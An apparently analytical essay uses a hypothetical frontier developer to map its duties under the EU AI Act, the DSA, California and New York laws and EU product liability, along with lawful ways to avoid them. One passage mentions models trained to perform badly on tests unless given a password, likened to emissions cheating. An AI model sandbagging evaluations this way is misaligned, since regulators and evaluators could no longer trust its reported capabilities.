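Suppose an American developer with $2 billion in annual revenue releases a new model in Europe and the United States in mid-December 2026. Training took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 30 times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk and three times the threshold in California and New York. The developer offers the model in three ways:

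- in its own chatbot, which has 70 million monthly users in the EU, 40 million of whom use its web search
- in a search engine that another company owns and the Commission has already designated
- through an API to a third company, whose companion app has 5 million users.

The three companies belong to separate groups, and neither customer fine-tunes the model.

### Who owes which duty

| Duties | Chatbot | Search engine | Companion app | Authority |
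|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, model | Developer | Developer | Developer | AI Office |
| AI Act, product | Developer | Search company | App company | AI Office for the chatbot and search engine, national authority for the app |
| DSA, systemic risk | Nobody, unless the Commission designates the chatbot | Search company | Nobody | Commission |
| California, frontier model (SB 53) | Developer | Developer | Developer | Office of Emergency Services for reports, attorney general for penalties |
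| California, companion chatbot (SB 243) | Developer, probably | Probably nobody | App company | Office of Suicide Prevention for annual reports from July 2027; injured people can also sue |
| New York, frontier model (RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027) | Developer | Developer | Developer | New office in the Department of Financial Services, attorney general for penalties |
| New York, companion chatbot | Developer, probably | Probably nobody | App company | Attorney general |

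The developer's duties for the model hardly change from one channel to the next, but the duties for the products vary widely. In the EU, the search company must assess systemic risks, pay for an audit and answer researchers' requests. The chatbot has 70 million users but no such duties yet. The companion app probably hosts the most personal conversations, yet its owner mainly has to tell people that a machine is answering, mark artificial output and avoid the banned practices. In California, by contrast, the app company has detailed duties towards its users, and the search company probably has none.

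The three main bills in Congress would add duties only for the developer. The FRONTIER Act would require an outside evaluation, the MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI draft would require government tests and impose some liability to third parties. The GUARD Act would instead require age checks for the chatbot and bar minors from the companion app.

### The 2025 taxonomy and the evidence so far

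Yew and colleagues list ways in which companies might avoid the AI Act. They include a strategy only if it complies with the letter of the law, defeats the law's purpose and saves the company something. The strategies form three groups: leaving the Act's scope, fitting into an exemption, and moving into a category with lighter duties. Seed producers had earlier left a law's scope when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, by using radiation and chemicals to breed crops that had similar qualities but were not covered by the rules.

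Most of the strategies in the first two groups would not help the developer in the example. Running the model abroad and having a person there read each answer before making a decision that affects someone in the EU might keep a few hundred loan applications outside the Act's scope, but it would not work for a chatbot with 70 million users. Moving the company or its servers would not help, because Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that place models on the EU market wherever they are based. The research exemption does not fit a commercial product, and the open-source exemption for models does not extend to the top tier. The developer's best opportunities are therefore in the choice of category.

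The direct savings would be small for a company with $2 billion in revenue. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 and add as much as 17% to development costs. A company that large would not redesign a chatbot to save €400,000, but it might to avoid a yearly audit or a delayed launch. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A penalty of that size also gives a large developer little reason to restructure.

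In 2025 Yew and colleagues found "little documentation of avoision in the wild" under the AI Act, which was still new, and relied largely on precedents from other fields. Companies' better-documented reaction to EU law is to launch products late or withhold features. Google left the EU out when it expanded its chatbot Bard to 180 countries in May 2023, and launched it there in July after discussions with the Irish data protection authority. In June 2024 Apple postponed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act. A month later Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, from the EU because of unpredictable regulation there.

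These companies gave up EU users for a time, so they were not offering the same product under lighter rules. None of the three blamed the AI Act's model duties, which did not yet apply. Companies also have ordinary reasons to launch in stages, such as translation work or limited computing power. They may also exaggerate the role of a law they want to change.

Meta's case comes closest to arbitrage. Its use policy for Llama 3.2 withheld the multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU, but allowed them to use finished products that contained the models. Because the policy allowed these products, it would probably not count as clearly excluding the EU under the Commission's later guidelines.

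### Counting only search users

The chatbot in the example is 5 million users below the DSA's threshold if only people who use its web search count, and 25 million above it if all its users count. The developer would naturally publish the lower number. Doing so is lawful if the number is accurate, because the DSA's definition of a search engine's user refers to people who see indexed information.

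OpenAI also reports only search users, and Search Engine Journal notes that the company calculated its figure solely to comply with the DSA. Counting users this way did not prevent designation, so it is not evidence that OpenAI tried to avoid it.

A developer closer to the threshold could also make its model search less often. Suppose that each of the 70 million users sends ten prompts a month, and that every prompt has the same chance, *p*, of triggering a search. The expected number of search users, in millions, is:

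70 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^10)

A chance of 8.1% gives about 40 million search users, and a chance of 9.8% gives about 45 million. Real users vary much more than this assumes, but a small change to one setting could decide whether the strictest tier applies. The developer could defend the change on business grounds, since searches cost money and slow down answers. But more answers would be outdated, and some users might move to a rival that checks the web.

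The Commission could respond with its own figure, a binding counting method or, if the company misled it, a fine. Growth may end the advantage anyway. If the share of the chatbot's users who use search stays the same, it will reach 45 million search users when it has about 79 million users in total.

### Conversation outside search

Once the chatbot passes the threshold and the Commission designates it, the developer might put web search behind a button or in a separate app. It could then argue that the duties to assess risks and pay for audits apply only to search. The DSA doesn't forbid this design, but the argument might fail because the Commission could treat the chat as a "related system", which the developer must also assess. The Vermeulen and Lemoine article also cites recital 84 of the DSA, which names algorithmic curation as a source of systemic risk. On that basis, the duties would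 cover how a model selects and cites its sources, even if they didn't cover ordinary conversation.

Separating search from chat would make the product worse, because users would have to guess which questions need the web. OpenAI has instead fully integrated search into ChatGPT, and people can make ChatGPT search the default search engine in their browser.

A developer is therefore more likely to use this gap when it writes its risk assessment than when it designs its product. It could leave long personal conversations out of the assessment without changing any code. If the Commission disagreed, the fine could reach 6% of turnover. OpenAI's duties as a designated service do not start until January, so nobody can yet say whether it will try this.

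### Harms that fall between the two EU laws

Hacker and colleagues test the DSA and the AI Act on three kinds of harm, with different results:

| Harm | Systemic risk under the DSA? | Systemic risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination on a large scale | Yes, expressly | Yes, in their view, though the evidence is mixed |
| False answers (hallucinations) | Yes, for example if they could distort an election | Doubtful, because better models make fewer of them |
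| Environmental damage | Arguably, through health and fundamental rights | Yes, in their view, because the most advanced models use the most resources |

The difficulty is deciding whether a risk is "specific" to the most capable models. For discrimination, they cite research suggesting that extra training can reduce some explicit bias in larger models, while implicit bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. They also argue that people use advanced models for more purposes and trust them more, so the same bias does more damage. This argument is reasonable, but it would apply equally to false answers, which they find much harder to fit into the Act.

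In the example, the DSA's risk duties apply only to the search engine. If the model gives a fifteen-year-old a wrong dose of paracetamol there, the search company has to consider the risk to minors. If it gives the same answer in the chatbot or the companion app, the developer can argue that older models made this mistake more often, so the risk is not specific to advanced ones. The developer could then leave the risk out of its assessment with almost no effort, and this would be lawful if its reading of the AI Act is correct.

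The Code of Practice limits this by listing hallucination among the model tendencies that signatories must consider. The AI Act's duty to manage risks in high-risk systems would also cover false answers, but most chatbots are not high-risk. In the nearest documented case, X left Grok out of its risk reports, but that case concerns the DSA, and the Commission has not yet decided whether X broke the law.

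Some serious harms would not count as systemic under any of these definitions. ChatGPT once falsely linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children. Hacker and colleagues accept that even an error this grave may not be a systemic risk if such errors remain rare. The person harmed needs a separate remedy, such as a claim under data protection or liability law.

### Splitting the model and the app between companies

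The developer could also sell its chatbot to a new company and supply the model under a contract. The developer would keep all its model duties in the EU, California and New York, but the buyer would take over the duties under the companion chatbot laws. A national authority would supervise the chatbot under the AI Act until the Commission designated it.

The sale would be lawful, but the developer would lose control of a product with 70 million users. It would keep control only if the sale were a formality, and the AI Office would stay in charge if both companies still belonged to one undertaking. The Digital Omnibus text published by the Council of the EU (2026) also lets the AI Office reopen a case closed in return for binding commitments if the relevant facts change materially. A company that promised to fix its chatbot and then sold it might therefore face the case again. X and xAI did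 the reverse, going from two companies to one group.

An easier method is to shift responsibility by contract, which Yew and colleagues call "finger-pointing". For example, when students asked Microsoft about their data, it argued that their school was the responsible "controller" under EU data protection law. Under the AI Act, a developer could describe its system's intended purpose narrowly. A customer that then used the system to grade pupils might become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all of a provider's duties.

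The developer could also avoid the high-risk rules itself by describing a product for schools as general-purpose. Yew and colleagues think this may already be happening, because companies are selling "general-purpose" AI for education. That evidence is weak, since a company can have good reasons to sell the same assistant to schools and offices. A regulator would learn more from the company's marketing and any special features for teachers.

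### Relying on recital 118

In the example, recital 118's presumption that a DSA assessment fulfils the corresponding AI Act duties could apply only to the search engine. The developer would still need a full assessment for the chatbot and the API, so the presumption would save it very little work.

The developer could gain more by training a separate model for the search company and offering it nowhere else. This would be lawful but expensive, and the developer would depend on another company's work to show that it had met its own duties. The gain would still be limited, because Article 55 contains no exception for such models.

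The recital is more useful to a company that owns both the model and the search engine, which could submit one thin assessment for both laws. Hacker and colleagues write that such an assessment might miss, for example, that a recommendation algorithm could send a model's biased answers mainly to vulnerable people.

### Staying below a computation threshold

Developers can also build a capable model without crossing a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more computation when the model answers. The EU counts training computation cumulatively, which limits the first three when the same developer did the earlier training. The fourth avoids every threshold that *Beyond Training* compares, because none of the regimes that set them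 bases a duty on computation used after training.

The developer in the example could also distill the large model into a smaller one, using a total of 8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is below the threshold in California and New York, so the small model would need no transparency report there. But it is still eight times the EU's threshold, and getting below that too would probably sacrifice much more capability. Even then, the AI Office can place a model in the top tier if it is capable enough.

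Distillation is lawful and common, and companies usually do it because small models are cheaper to run, so it is very hard to prove that a company did it to avoid legal duties. Yew and colleagues also suggest that companies might spread training over so many devices that they could plausibly claim not to know the total computation used. Regulators would have trouble checking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing regimes have no independent technical way to verify the training computation a company reports.

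Choosing favourable benchmarks may be lawful, but a developer that gave the AI Office results it had deliberately lowered would be supplying misleading information. Researchers have trained models to do badly on a test unless the prompt contains a password. Yew and colleagues compare this with the devices Volkswagen used to cheat in emissions tests.

The companion app's owner can stay below a threshold even more easily. In the EU, it would normally become the provider of a modified model only if it used more than 10^26 FLOP for the modification, a third of the original model's training compute. It might need only 10^22 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of that threshold, to make the model more flirtatious or less likely to end a conversation. Instructions alone could have a similar effect. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the AI Office could object to a small but dangerous change. *Defining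 AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the Commission's guidelines still leave it unclear which modified models the Act covers, because they do not clearly define an AI model.

### Supplying only an API

If the developer closed its chatbot and kept only the API, it would no longer risk designation, would probably fall outside the companion chatbot laws, and would have no transparency duty to the public as a chatbot provider. It would keep the duties that apply to the model itself. Nothing prevents a company from doing this, but here it would mean losing 70 million users and the income from them.

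OpenAI opened its API in 2020, more than two years before it released ChatGPT and long before any of these laws applied, so selling API access does not by itself suggest that a company is trying to avoid them.

Even so, a developer can leave most of the work to the customer, as OpenAI's guidance on serving minors does. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 also required customers to indemnify OpenAI against other people's claims arising from their applications. Under such a term, the app company in the example might have to pay the developer's costs and any damages if a user's family sued the developer over the companion app.

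Terms like these are common in software contracts, and they make sense because the customer decides what the app is for. They can also reduce safety if the customer is too small to run the safeguards or pay the damages. A contract cannot transfer the developer's public duties. If the developer's assessment under the AI Act promised that customers would run safeguards, the developer would still have to show the AI Office that the risk was acceptable. Under the Code of Practice, however, it need only describe integrations it knows about, so it has little reason to ask whether customers followed its advice.

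### Component makers under the Product Liability Directive

From 9 December 2026, EU liability law will limit what a developer can gain by selling only through an API. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that reach the market after 8 December. It lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless.

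Software counts as a product under the directive, and according to DataGuidance's *EU*, recital 13 treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A component can be intangible, such as a digital service the product depends on. A model that an app calls through an API fits this description well, although no court has confirmed it.

Suppose the companion app gives the fifteen-year-old dangerous advice about paracetamol, and they are seriously injured. The app company would be liable as the manufacturer if the app was defective. The developer would be liable too if three conditions were met:

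1. The model was itself defective.
2. The app company had integrated the model or agreed to its integration.
3. The model's defect made the app defective.

The developer would have a defence if it could prove that the fault lay in the app's design, or in instructions the app company had given it. This defence could be the main point of dispute. If the app company had told the model never to end a conversation or mention a helpline, the developer would blame that instruction, and the family would reply that a safe model should refuse to follow it. A court would also consider foreseeable use and the needs of the product's intended users, which matters for an app popular with teenagers.

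If both companies were liable, the family could claim the full amount from either, and no contract could limit that claim. The companies could still argue about who finally pays. The directive expressly upholds an agreement protecting a software supplier from its customer's claims only if the supplier is a small company, which a frontier developer is not. It leaves most other questions about claims between the companies to national law.

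The family would have to prove the defect, the injury and the connection between them, but a court could order the companies to disclose evidence. If a company refused, the court would presume that its product was defective, as it would if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) warns technology companies that a breach of the AI Act can trigger this presumption. A missing training summary would hardly help the family, though, because the duty to provide one is not meant to prevent poisoning.

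Keeping a model behind an API also makes one defence against product liability harder for the developer to use. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, that was still within its control, and a developer can still change a model it offers through an API.

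The biggest uncertainty is whether a bad answer counts as a defect. Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) points out that information is not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it had printed wrong health advice. A developer could argue that its model's answer is also just information. The better view is that the family's complaint is about software that responded unsafely to a particular person, but a court may disagree.

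The directive can cover harm from emotional dependency if it is medically recognised damage to psychological health, but Michot and Kristensen expect uncertainty about which conditions qualify and what evidence courts will want. A teenager with diagnosed depression might have a claim against the companion app's owner even if no authority regards the app as a systemic risk. Spending too many evenings with the app would not be enough for a claim.

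### Proposed repairs

Some proposals need no new legislation. The Commission could adopt a counting method for chatbots that search the web. If it followed Lorente and Gardhouse and counted everyone with automatic access to search, the developer in the example would have 70 million users and no reason to make its model search less. It is a fair objection that this method would also cover chatbots that hardly ever search, but a threshold that depends on a hidden setting is worse, because neither users nor competitors can check it. The Commission could also explain what a "related system" is when it decides the case against X, as Vergnolle hopes.

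To address the harms that neither law covers, Hacker and colleagues would drop the AI Act's market requirement and stop limiting systemic risk to the most advanced models. The Act would then apply to false answers, but it could also give many smaller developers duties designed for a handful of large ones. Lawmakers would need to make those duties proportionate to a model's reach.

Yew and colleagues want lawmakers to state that an AI system stays within the Act when a company places a person or ordinary software between the model and the user. They also recommend risk assessments by independent third parties, and technical standards for choosing benchmarks and for counting computation when training runs on many devices. Of these measures, independent assessment would best counter narrowly written risk reports, if the company could not choose the most lenient assessor.

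Raising the EU's threshold could widen a gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly. The new threshold would match the one in the American laws, and the large model in the example would stay in the top tier. But the distilled model, with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, would no longer be in that tier automatically. Regular reviews are a good idea, but a higher threshold would make it more important for the AI Office to look for capable models below it.

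Companies that modify a model could have the intermediate duties that Hacker and Holweg propose. The companion app's owner would then have to assess a substantial change to the model before releasing it, even if the change required little computation.

New York could deal with part of the API gap sooner. The state's new office could use its rulemaking power to require large developers to report when a model they have already released enters a search engine or a companion app with millions of users. The developer may not know how many people use a customer's app, so its API contract would have to require the customer to report that number.
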